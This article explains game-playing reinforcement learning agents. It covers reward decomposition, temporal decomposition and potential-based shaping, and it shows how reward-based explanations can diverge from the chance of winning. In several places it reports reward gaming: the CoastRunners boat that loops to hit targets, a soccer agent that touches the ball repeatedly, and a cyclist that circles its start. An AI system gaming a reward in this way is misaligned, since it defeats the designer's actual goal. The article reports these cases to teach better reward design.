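# Explaining a Game Agent's Moves by the Rewards They Earn or by Their Effect on Winning

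## What a game agent maximises and what it means to explain a move

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to help people understand the decisions of agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers often test it on games because a game has clear rules, a long series of choices and a clear result. One way to explain an agent's move is by the points, captures or other rewards that the agent expected from it. Another is by how the move changed the chance of winning. The two explanations can differ for the many agents that learn from rewards for more than the final result.

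### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a game as a series of steps. At each step the agent faces a state, which is the current situation in the game. In chess, the state consists of the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few other facts, such as the right to castle. The agent then takes an action, which in chess is a legal move. The game passes to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can either specify one action for each state or give each possible action a probability.

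The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. In card games with hidden hands, what the player can see at one moment doesn't meet this condition, so an agent has to work from the history of what it has seen. A two-player game fits the model if we treat the opponent as part of the environment, so that the next state is the position after the opponent has replied. Every value defined below therefore depends on who the opponent is.

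Someone has to decide which events in a game earn the agent a reward. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. Their basic scheme gave a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill (which makes the ghosts edible for a while) and −10 for dying. Ghosts eaten one after another earned 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each named part of such a scheme is called a reward component.

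A designer could also give a reward of 1 for winning the game and nothing for anything else. This sparse reward makes learning slow, since the agent gets almost no feedback until it happens to win. The common remedy is to add shaped reward, which the agent earns for intermediate events during play. A known hazard is that the agent may pursue this extra reward instead of trying to win. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for making contact with the ball and may learn to touch it over and over.

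### From rewards to values

The agent's objective is the total reward over the rest of the game, which is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Between these values, a reward counts less the later it arrives. For example, Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

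Dice, opponents and the agent's own random choices all make the return uncertain, so the theory works with averages. Write E[…] for an average over everything that might happen, s for the state, a for the action and π for the policy. Three quantities then do most of the work:

- The state value, V(s) = E[G | s, π], is the return to expect from state s when policy π makes all the choices.
- The action value, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a, π], is the return to expect when the agent first takes action a in state s and policy π makes the choices after that.
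- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference between them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains these in chess terms. The state value rates a position for a player with a fixed style. The action value rates one particular move in that position, and the advantage shows how much better or worse the move is than what the player usually does there. Because the advantage is measured against the policy's own play, it averages to zero over the policy's choices in any state. If a policy always makes the same move in some state, that move's advantage is exactly zero, however good or bad the move is.

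In an example from Rawat, the action with the lower immediate reward has the higher value. The owner of a worn machine can keep it and earn 0.2 this period, or replace it and lose 0.5. But a good machine earns 1 per period, and with γ = 0.9 and the best possible choices afterwards, replacing has an action value of about 4.31, compared with about 4.08 for keeping. The best policy replaces the machine, so the state value is also about 4.31, and keeping has an advantage of about −0.23.

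The same thing happens in games, sometimes to the surprise of the people who set the rewards. Septon and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent trained on their basic reward scheme went mainly for normal pills. Each pill gives the smallest reward in the maze, but there are a great many of them. To get an agent that preferred ghosts, they had to multiply the ghost reward by 10 and cut the weight of the other components.

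In all but very small games, nobody knows the true values. The agent learns estimates of them, typically with a neural network, and acts on the estimates. The action values a user sees are these estimates, and they can be wrong.

### When the action value is a win probability

Suppose that the only reward is 1 at the end of a won game, that everything else earns 0, and that there is no discounting (γ = 1). The return from any point in the game is then 1 if the agent goes on to win and 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1:

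Q(s, a) = 1 × P(win | s, a, π) + 0 × P(no win | s, a, π) = P(win | s, a, π)

So the action value is the probability of winning after the move, the state value is the probability of winning before the agent chooses a move, and the advantage is the difference between the two. In this special case, explaining a move by its expected reward is the same as explaining it by the chance of winning.

This result holds only for this policy against this opponent, and a stronger player in the same position could have a quite different chance of winning. It also depends on how the designer scores the outcome of a game. A natural scheme for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which makes the value equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A move that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws then has the same value, 0.3, as a move that wins 60% of the time and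 loses 30%.

Discounting also makes the action value differ from the chance of winning. With γ = 0.99, a certain win in 17 steps is worth 0.843, while a 99% chance of a win in 15 steps is worth 0.851, so an agent that maximises discounted return takes the quicker, slightly riskier line. Shaped reward is a bigger problem, because the action value becomes a sum of points, income and winning, and the chance of a win can't be recovered from the total alone.

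One of Murphy's examples shows why a designer might give up values that can be read as win probabilities. An agent moves along a strip of five cells, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the cell at one end. Without discounting, if the agent starts in the middle cell and plays perfectly after its first move, a step towards the goal and a step away from it both have an action value of 1, since the agent can always turn round. The values therefore don't show which move is better. With γ = 0.9, the two steps are worth 0.9 and about 0.73, so the agent can tell that it should move towards the goal. Discounting and shaping both provide this sort of guidance, but the agent's values are then no longer win probabilities.

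### Two meanings of "local"

The literature divides explanation methods into local and global, terms taken from machine learning in general. In that wider field, a local explanation accounts for a model's prediction on one data point, and a global explanation covers the whole model (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). For agents, a local explanation usually means one that explains a choice of action, and a global explanation one that describes the whole policy. Saulières (2026), in a review of more than 250 papers also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, credits these definitions to an earlier survey by Puiutta and Veith. Saulières adds an intermediate category for explanations of a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment.

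In everyday use, though, "local" also means close at hand, and some technical writing uses it in this sense too. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that compares the agent's action with one proposed by the user. Its aggregated explanations give the effect of each class of reward over a complete run, while its local explanations focus on the agent's "near-horizon", the stretch of play around the two actions. Readers who see both senses can easily assume that a local explanation must be about immediate gains and that only a global one can be about winning.

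That conclusion runs two questions together. One is how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers, a single move or the whole policy. The other is which yardstick it applies, reward or the final result. The answers are independent of each other, and all four combinations exist:

| | Yardstick: reward | Yardstick: final result |
|---|---|---|
| **One move** | Bars that split a Pac-Man agent's expected reward for a move into pills, ghosts and dying | "Going left gives a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal" |
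| **The whole policy** | A selection of the game states in which the agent's choice mattered most for expected reward | The average contribution of one feature of the board to the agent's results, in a game that pays only for winning |

Both examples in the reward column come from Septon and colleagues. The bars are an example of reward decomposition, which keeps a separate action value for each reward component. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS selects the states by searching records of the agent's play for those with the largest gap between action values, originally measured as the highest value minus the lowest. The selected states give some information about the whole policy, but their importance is measured by the reward scheme. If captures earn large rewards, states with captures at stake will fill the selection, whether or not they decided any games.

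The example at top right is from *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), which proposes that a learning robot justify an action by its probability of completing the task, on the grounds that non-experts can understand a probability much more easily than an action value. Another of the paper's sample explanations compares an action that has an 85% chance of success with one that has 38%. An 85% chance doesn't count in a move's favour if every other move offers 90%, so any statement about what a move contributed needs a baseline for comparison.

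*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) supplies a method for the remaining cell. A Shapley value divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. The paper applies it to the features of a state by calculating how the agent would perform if it could not observe some of them anywhere in the environment, then averaging over the states the agent visits. This performance is a win probability only where winning is the sole reward. The method also credits the result to pieces of information rather than to decisions. A simpler global measure based on the final result is the win rate, the share of games the agent wins over a stated set of games and opponents.

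Research covers the top row unevenly. Among papers that explain a single action by its expected consequences, Saulières counts ten that use reward, eight of them through reward decomposition, and only four that use the probability of reaching a certain state or type of state, such as the goal.

The choice of measure also affects what an explanation is about. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explaining an agent's behaviour (why a vehicle turns right at the first junction) from explaining outcomes (the total distance it travels) and from explaining predictions of those outcomes. A reward-based justification explains an action by the rewards the agent expected from it, so it concerns behaviour and rests on the agent's predictions. A win contribution concerns an outcome. It is the difference that an action or a kind of decision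 makes to the probability of winning, compared with a stated baseline, and it can be large even for a move the agent made for a different reason.

### A running example

In this example, an agent plays a strategy game that rewards captures, income and winning. In one position, it can choose between two actions, Capture and Guard. The reward is 5 for a win and 0 for a loss, the game has no draws, and rewards are not discounted. The figures are averages over many continuations in which the agent follows its policy against one fixed opponent.

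| | Capture | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the capture | 3 | 0 |
| Later income | 1 | 1.5 |
| Probability of winning | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reward if the agent wins | 5 | 5 |

In this position the agent always captures.

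## How a move is justified by its expected rewards

An agent that has learned ordinary action values can rank its moves, but the values don't show why one move ranks above another. In the running example, Capture has an action value of 3 + 1 + 0.55 × 5 = 6.75 and Guard has 0 + 1.5 + 0.70 × 5 = 5.0, so the agent captures. An ordinary agent stores only the two totals. Reward decomposition trains an agent to store the parts of each total as well.

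Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed the idea as a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). In their example, an agent in a racing game swerves, and its action values don't show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle. The problem gets worse with more kinds of reward. OpenAI trained an agent for the team battle game Dota 2 on the sum of more than ten, for things like kills, deaths and net worth.

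### One action value for each component

With reward decomposition, the reward for each action is a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each reward component. The total reward is their sum:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

The agent still tries to maximise the total, but it learns a separate action value for each component i:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[discounted sum of future rewards from component i | s, a, π]

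The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the parts add up exactly to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Every Qᵢ refers to the same policy π, which the agent follows to pursue all the components together. In the running example, the winning component for Capture is 2.75, the reward of 5 times the 0.55 chance of winning. This is the chance for an agent that also keeps playing for captures and income. An agent that played only to win might win more often from the same position.

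### Three ways to learn the parts

In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent corrects its estimates after every step. Suppose that it takes action a in state s, receives its rewards and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. With reward decomposition, it does this for every component:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [Rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

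The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The action a′ stands for the agent's next move, and the choice of a′ determines which future the estimates describe. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three algorithms that differ only in this choice:

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update | What Qᵢ comes to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action that maximises the total Q₁(s′, a′) + … + Qₙ(s′, a′), the same for every component | Reward from component i under the policy that is best for the total |
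| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The action that maximises Qᵢ(s′, a′), a separate choice for each component | Reward from component i if the agent pursued nothing else from its next move on |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes in s′, including random moves | Reward from component i under the policy the agent follows in training |

HRA came from earlier work on making agents learn faster. It is weak as a source of explanations because each component describes a different future. In the running example, HRA would value winning as though the agent played purely to win from its next move on, and captures as though it played purely for captures. The agent cannot do both, so the sum of these best-case values is generally too high, and a policy that follows it can be arbitrarily bad no matter how long the agent trains.

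Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in Cliffworld, a small grid with rewards of −10 for a cliff, −20 for a monster, +10 for gold bars, and +1 and +15 for two treasures. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode, but collecting gold does not. The best route goes around a range of cliffs to the larger treasure. In the cell directly below that treasure, the correct move is up. HRA moved right instead, bumped into the wall and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out.

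The component values showed why. Moving up earns 15 at once, while bumping into the wall and then moving up would earn 15 one step later, which is worth 14.85 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. HRA's treasure estimates were therefore nearly the same for both moves. But moving up ends the episode, and after any other move the agent could still fetch the gold. HRA added the value of that gold to the value of the treasure, so the total for bumping into the wall was higher. At the next step the agent was in the same cell with the same estimates, so it bumped into the wall again and never collected the gold included in those estimates.

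drSARSA has a milder problem. During training, an agent has to make some random moves to try out alternatives. drSARSA's values include the effects of these moves, but the trained agent, whose moves need explaining, usually plays without them. Next to a cliff, for instance, the values include the risk of a random step over the edge. Making random moves very rare doesn't solve this, because the agent would then seldom try the moves it doesn't prefer, and an explanation that compares two moves needs accurate values for both.

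In drQ, all the components share one next action, the one with the highest total value. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components then converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table, but not drDQN, the neural-network version the researchers built for games with too many states for a table. Cliffworld is small enough that they could calculate the true component values and compare the networks' estimates with them. The errors of drDQN and of a neural version of drSARSA fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

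### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, we subtract the component values of b from those of a. The result is the reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δᵢ(s, a, b) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

A positive Δᵢ is a reason for a, and a negative one is a reason for b. For the running example, with Capture as a and Guard as b, the differences are:

| Component | Capture | Guard | Difference |
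|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Income | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Winning | 2.75 | 3.5 | −0.75 |
| Total | 6.75 | 5.0 | +1.75 |

Researchers usually draw the differences as a bar chart. With three components the chart is easy to read, but with ten or more it can overwhelm people. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). It consists of a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻.

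The calculation starts with d, the combined size of all the disadvantages of a:

d = sum of |Δᵢ| over the components with Δᵢ < 0

MSX⁺ is then the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M such that the sum of Δᵢ over M is greater than d

To find it, we add advantages from the largest down until their sum passes d. The purpose of MSX⁻ is to show why every member of MSX⁺ had to be there. It uses v, the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one:

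MSX⁻ = the smallest set M such that the sum of |Δᵢ| over M, counting disadvantages only, is greater than v

If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the larger sum is used in both cases. For example, suppose an action has advantages of 4 and 3 and disadvantages of 5 and 0.5. The disadvantages add up to d = 5.5, which is more than the advantage of 4 alone, so MSX⁺ contains both advantages. Leaving out the smaller advantage gives v = 4. The disadvantage of 5 exceeds v by itself, so MSX⁻ contains only that disadvantage, and the explanation leaves out the 0.5.

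In the running example, d = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The capture alone is worth 3, which exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only the capture. Removing it leaves v = 0. Either disadvantage exceeds 0, so the rule picks the larger one, winning. In words, the agent captured because of the reward for the capture, even though this lowered its expected reward from winning.

A display or sentence that gives only the sufficient reasons for the move would include the capture but leave out everything after "even though". The list of disadvantages does include winning, but as −0.75 units of reward, so a reader has to know that a win is worth 5 to see that the agent gave up 15 percentage points of its chance of winning. Whether winning is listed also depends on the reward scheme. If a win were worth 2 and the agent played on in the same way, the winning component would differ by only −0.3. Income, at −0.5, would then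 be the only component in MSX⁻, and the short explanation would leave out winning.

### What the method revealed in Lunar Lander

The people who build agents were the first to use these explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried theirs on Lunar Lander, a standard test game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it on a pad. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash and is penalized for the fuel its engines use. Shaped rewards depend on the rocket's angle, speed and distance from the pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

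The agents trained with drDQN and drSARSA landed safely and consistently. In a typical state near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted mostly of speed and distance from the pad, which are both shaped rewards. The researchers had expected the danger of crashing to be the main reason. Shaped rewards also made up most of the explanation at other points in the game, and the researchers concluded that these rewards almost entirely governed the agents' choices.

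The bars may also be short because each comparison covers only a single decision. A lander makes many small decisions, and a good policy can usually correct a poor one at the next step, so one action rarely changes the chance of a crash by much. The crash penalty can therefore matter a great deal to the policy as a whole and still hardly appear in a comparison of two actions.

The component values also revealed faults that were not visible in the totals. The HRA agent never learned to land, and either flew out of the frame or toppled over. Just before one crash, the bars showed that it preferred to do nothing because firing the engine would bring penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The researchers also noticed large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced these to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights.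 It produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them.

Three years later, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of diagnosis a routine part of building an agent. The paper used actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses the actions and another estimates their values. These methods suit actions that are quantities, such as how hard to fire an engine. Simply splitting the value network made the agents perform worse in many settings. After two changes to the training procedure, they did about as well as ordinary agents across eight test environments, and slightly better on average.

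When an action is a quantity, there may be no obvious alternative to compare it with. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measured each component's influence, which is roughly how far the agent's choice would move if that component were missing:

influence of component i = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, λ is a step size, and the gradient ∇ₐ gives the direction in which a value rises as the action changes, and how steeply it rises. The two totals differ only by component i, so the measure depends on how steeply that component's value changes with the action. A component whose value is high whatever the agent does therefore has little influence.

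In ten training runs of Lunar Lander, the shaped rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted as possible over-reliance on shaping. The influence of the crash penalty started high and fell, while the landing reward had little influence in the earliest part of training. These results are consistent with the earlier study, which used a different algorithm and measure.

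Two of their repairs show how a designer can use such information. In Lunar Lander, the estimates for the landing reward went flat just after touchdown, when they should have been rising. The game gives this reward only many steps later, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. The estimates improved once the agent could also observe how long it had been still. In a harder game, a two-legged robot has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, so the agent could settle into standing still. Starting the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 got the robot moving sooner.

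### When the rewards arrive

Component values show which rewards the agent expects but not when it expects them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value by time step instead:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γᵏ⁻¹E[rₖ] + (the expected value of everything after step k)

In their introductory example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 each, or up a path to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down has an action value of 3.52 and flying up has 3.26. These two values don't show when the rewards arrive. The expected discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up. Both paths give 4 in total before discounting, so flying down has the higher value only because the coins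 come sooner.

The method can be applied to an existing agent. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man to output the expected reward for each coming step. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, but processed about 10% fewer steps per second in training. The training setup clips rewards to the range −1 to 1, so in games where every reward is positive, the expected reward at a step is also the estimated probability of scoring at that step. In one Space Invaders position, the agent's estimates showed a likely reward every eight or nine steps. The estimates for later rewards were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain.

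Another of their examples is from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at targets. It compares firing now with doing nothing for one step. The difference between the two lists of expected rewards had one spike in favour of firing, soon followed by one in favour of waiting, and after that the lists were almost the same. Towers and colleagues infer that if the agent didn't fire now, it would probably fire a moment later and collect the same reward. A single bar for points would show only that firing was slightly better. The split by time shows that firing now was better because it would bring the points sooner, and that the choice made no lasting difference to the score over the 40 steps of the forecast.

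The two kinds of split can be combined. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, estimate each reward component at each future step, or the probability that a chosen event will happen at that step. They tested this on a simulated taxi that must deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, with occasional traffic delays. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed a visit to the petrol station first and a pickup only from about step 18. A user could see from the two forecasts where the policy's threshold for refuelling lay, which a single action value doesn't show.

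The taxi's world was small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could also measure the errors. The average squared errors were mostly around one or two ten-thousandths, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the largest error in a predicted probability was 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and 0.2 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. Most comparisons would be sound, but a user who asks about one particular rejected action can't tell from the average whether its forecast is one of the bad ones.

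### How the method is used now

Researchers often combine reward decomposition with other methods. Of the eight papers on it that Saulières counts up to 2024, six do so. One adds maps of the parts of the screen that affected the agent's choice, and tests the combination on people. Others add summaries of the whole policy, or show what would have happened after a different action. Lin and colleagues kept the comparison of two actions but replaced the reward components with user-chosen features of the future.

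In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that the method requires someone to know the structure of the reward before training starts, and that component values don't show which parts of the state produced them. In Gopher, an Atari game in which the player protects a garden, the agent can earn rewards by hitting the gopher or filling its holes. A bar for each reward shows how much the agent expects from it, but not what on the screen the estimate depends on. Their method trains the agent to pick out a separate, small set of state features for each reward.

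Language models can also automate some of this work. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets a user ask about an agent in ordinary words. One language model chooses the type of explanation, another rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns the components separately, and a third explains the resulting chart. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller that pumps water between four tanks and has to keep two of them at set levels. The system chose the right type of explanation for about 97% of 90 test questions. They offer worked examples as evidence of the explanations' quality.

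Unlike drQ, Kim and colleagues' system gets the component values by running a simulator forward from the action in question, so the agent doesn't have to be retrained. These values are the rewards that would follow the action in the simulator, which may differ from what the agent itself estimated. If they do, the chart could show the consequences correctly but still misrepresent why the agent acted.

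The applications have spread beyond games to robots that work alongside people and to industrial control. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, still presents drQ with the same vector of rewards that Juozapaitis and colleagues used in 2019. Since then, researchers have mainly changed what they build around the method.

### What a reward-based justification establishes

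If an agent always takes the action with the highest total, and the total is the sum of its component values, then the differences between two actions' component values fully explain why it prefers one to the other. In the running example, these differences add up to +1.75, the full gap between the two totals. The explanation holds even when the estimates are wrong. In Cliffworld, HRA's values correctly showed that the agent walked into the wall because it expected gold it would never collect.

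But people also read the bars as forecasts, so the component values have to be accurate for the policy the agent actually follows. Designers can test this by letting the agent play on many times and comparing the rewards it collects with its estimates, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the landing reward. To test a rejected action, they have to make the agent take it once and then follow its policy again. If the values pass this test, the explanation is a faithful account of the agent's preference, because it gives both the rewards that decided the choice and the rewards the agent can expect.

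MacGlashan and colleagues note that some methods train the policy directly on the rewards the agent has collected, without choosing actions by their estimated values. Component values for such an agent describe what its actions are likely to earn, but they may not be why it chose those actions.

If the values are accurate, they show that the agent in the running example captured because the 3 units of reward for the capture outweighed losses of 0.5 in income and 0.75 in winning. Since winning is a separate component and there is no discounting, we can divide −0.75 by the reward of 5 for winning to get the change in the chance of winning, −0.15. The justification is correct, even though capturing made the agent less likely to win than Guard would have.

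## When reward and the chance of winning disagree

Whether an agent gives up some of its chance of winning to earn other rewards, as the agent in the running example does, depends on how large a reward its designer sets for winning compared with everything else.

### The condition for a disagreement

Suppose that a win earns a reward of w, a loss earns nothing and there is no discounting. Write P(s, a) for the probability of winning after action a, and O(s, a) for all the other rewards the agent can expect after it. The action value is then:

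Q(s, a) = w P(s, a) + O(s, a)

Let b be an action that gives a better chance of winning than a. The agent still prefers a if Q(s, a) is greater than Q(s, b), which we can rearrange as:

O(s, a) − O(s, b) > w [P(s, b) − P(s, a)]

The agent accepts a lower chance of winning whenever the gain in other rewards exceeds w times the loss in win probability. In the running example, Capture earns 4 in other rewards and Guard earns 1.5, a difference of 2.5. Capture also lowers the win probability by 0.15, which at w = 5 is equivalent to losing 0.75 in reward. The agent would choose Guard only if w were above 2.5 / 0.15, or about 16.7.

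That figure applies only if the agent plays the rest of the game as before. An agent trained with a much larger w would probably play differently later too, which would change the other figures in the example. A designer therefore can't find the right weight from a single position.

The condition also implies that one unit of other reward is worth 1/w in win probability, so at w = 5 the agent will give up as much as 20 percentage points to gain one unit. Some schemes also subtract w for a loss. If the game has no draws, winning instead of losing is then worth 2w, and one unit of other reward is worth 1/(2w) in win probability.

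If the agent has a separate, undiscounted reward component for winning, its reward difference explanation (the bar chart that compares two actions) already contains the win contribution. We get it by dividing the winning bar by w, as in the running example, or by 2w if a loss gives a reward of −w. When reward and the chance of winning disagree, the winning bar counts against the chosen action.

Making w very large might prevent disagreements, but large rewards can make learning algorithms perform worse, according to informal experience reported in *Gym-μRTS* (2021). The paper presents a research platform built on a small real-time strategy game, and it avoids a very large reward for winning for this reason. Its agents earned 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 4 for each combat unit they produced, and 1 for each worker, each harvested resource and each valid attack. Winning instead of losing was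 thus worth as much as producing five combat units, and the paper notes that agents could earn more from these other rewards than from winning outright. The researchers kept a separate record of wins and losses for reporting results.

### Looking only at the immediate reward

The simplest reward-based justification for a move is the reward it earns immediately. That reward can favor the worse move for winning even when the agent chooses the better one. Suppose w in the running example were 20 and the other figures stayed the same. Capture would have an action value of 4 + 11 = 15 and Guard 1.5 + 14 = 15.5, so the agent would guard, which is also the better move for winning. But Guard earns nothing immediately and Capture earns 3, so anyone who looked only at immediate rewards would think the agent had made a mistake.

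Action values avoid this problem, but they don't help if the later rewards themselves pay for the wrong things.

### Shaped rewards

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). According to DeepMind (2020), the best policy for this reward was to go in circles and hit the same green blocks repeatedly. If an agent can repeat a loop like this without limit, and rewards are not discounted, no fixed reward for finishing is large enough to outweigh the points from the loop.

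Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to add shaped reward without this effect. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, explains the idea with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can keep gaining reward without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

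The solution is to charge the agent for going back exactly what it earned for going forward. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. The agent still earns 2 for a step forward, but it now loses 4 for a step back. Going forward and back loses it 2 in total, the same as without shaping.

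To see why this works in general, follow a game through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the shaped rewards, discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the game, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did afterwards. If we average over everything that might happen, the action value with shaping, Q′, is:

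Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping therefore shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The order of the actions stays the same, so the best policy without shaping is also the best policy with it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for the best policy, and Klassen points out that the equation holds for any policy. In a comparison of two actions, the shift cancels:

Q′(s, a) − Q′(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

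The shaping term does not cancel in a comparison of immediate rewards. If action a leads to state s₁ and action b leads to state s₂, shaping changes the difference between their immediate rewards by γ[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₂)].

Suppose the designer of the running example replaced the capture reward with a potential of 3 for each piece the agent has captured. Capture would still earn 3 at once, but the agent would lose those 3 at the end of the game, when the potential returns to 0. The capture component would then be the same for both actions, and the totals would be 1 + 2.75 = 3.75 for Capture and 1.5 + 3.5 = 5.0 for Guard, so the agent would guard. An explanation based on immediate rewards would still show 3 in favour of capturing, while a comparison of action values would show a capture bar of zero.

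Designers can use this result to check whether a shaped reward is potential-based. If it is, its bar should disappear whenever they compare two actions. If the bar remains, either the agent's estimates are wrong or the reward isn't potential-based. Designers commonly break this condition by leaving the potential in place when the game ends. The agent then keeps 3 for every captured piece and again has a reason to prefer captures to wins.

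Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling all rewards can produce a worse policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended this result by identifying all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For games with several players, Lu and colleagues (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from different action values. The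 potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, which the agent can correct as it learns from play.

The best guess of a state's value is its true value under the best policy. In a game that rewards only winning, that value is the reward for a win, w, times the chance of winning, so ideal reward shaping would reward the agent for each increase in its chance of winning.

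Designers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaped rewards that lack it. One of the best-known game agents also relied on such rewards.

### The rewards of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. In this game, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the agent's rewards, which included 5 for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks, 4.5 for destroying a third-tier tower and small amounts for gold and experience. The researchers rewarded events that players generally agree are good. They based the scheme loosely on potential-based shaping but state that its guarantees do not apply.

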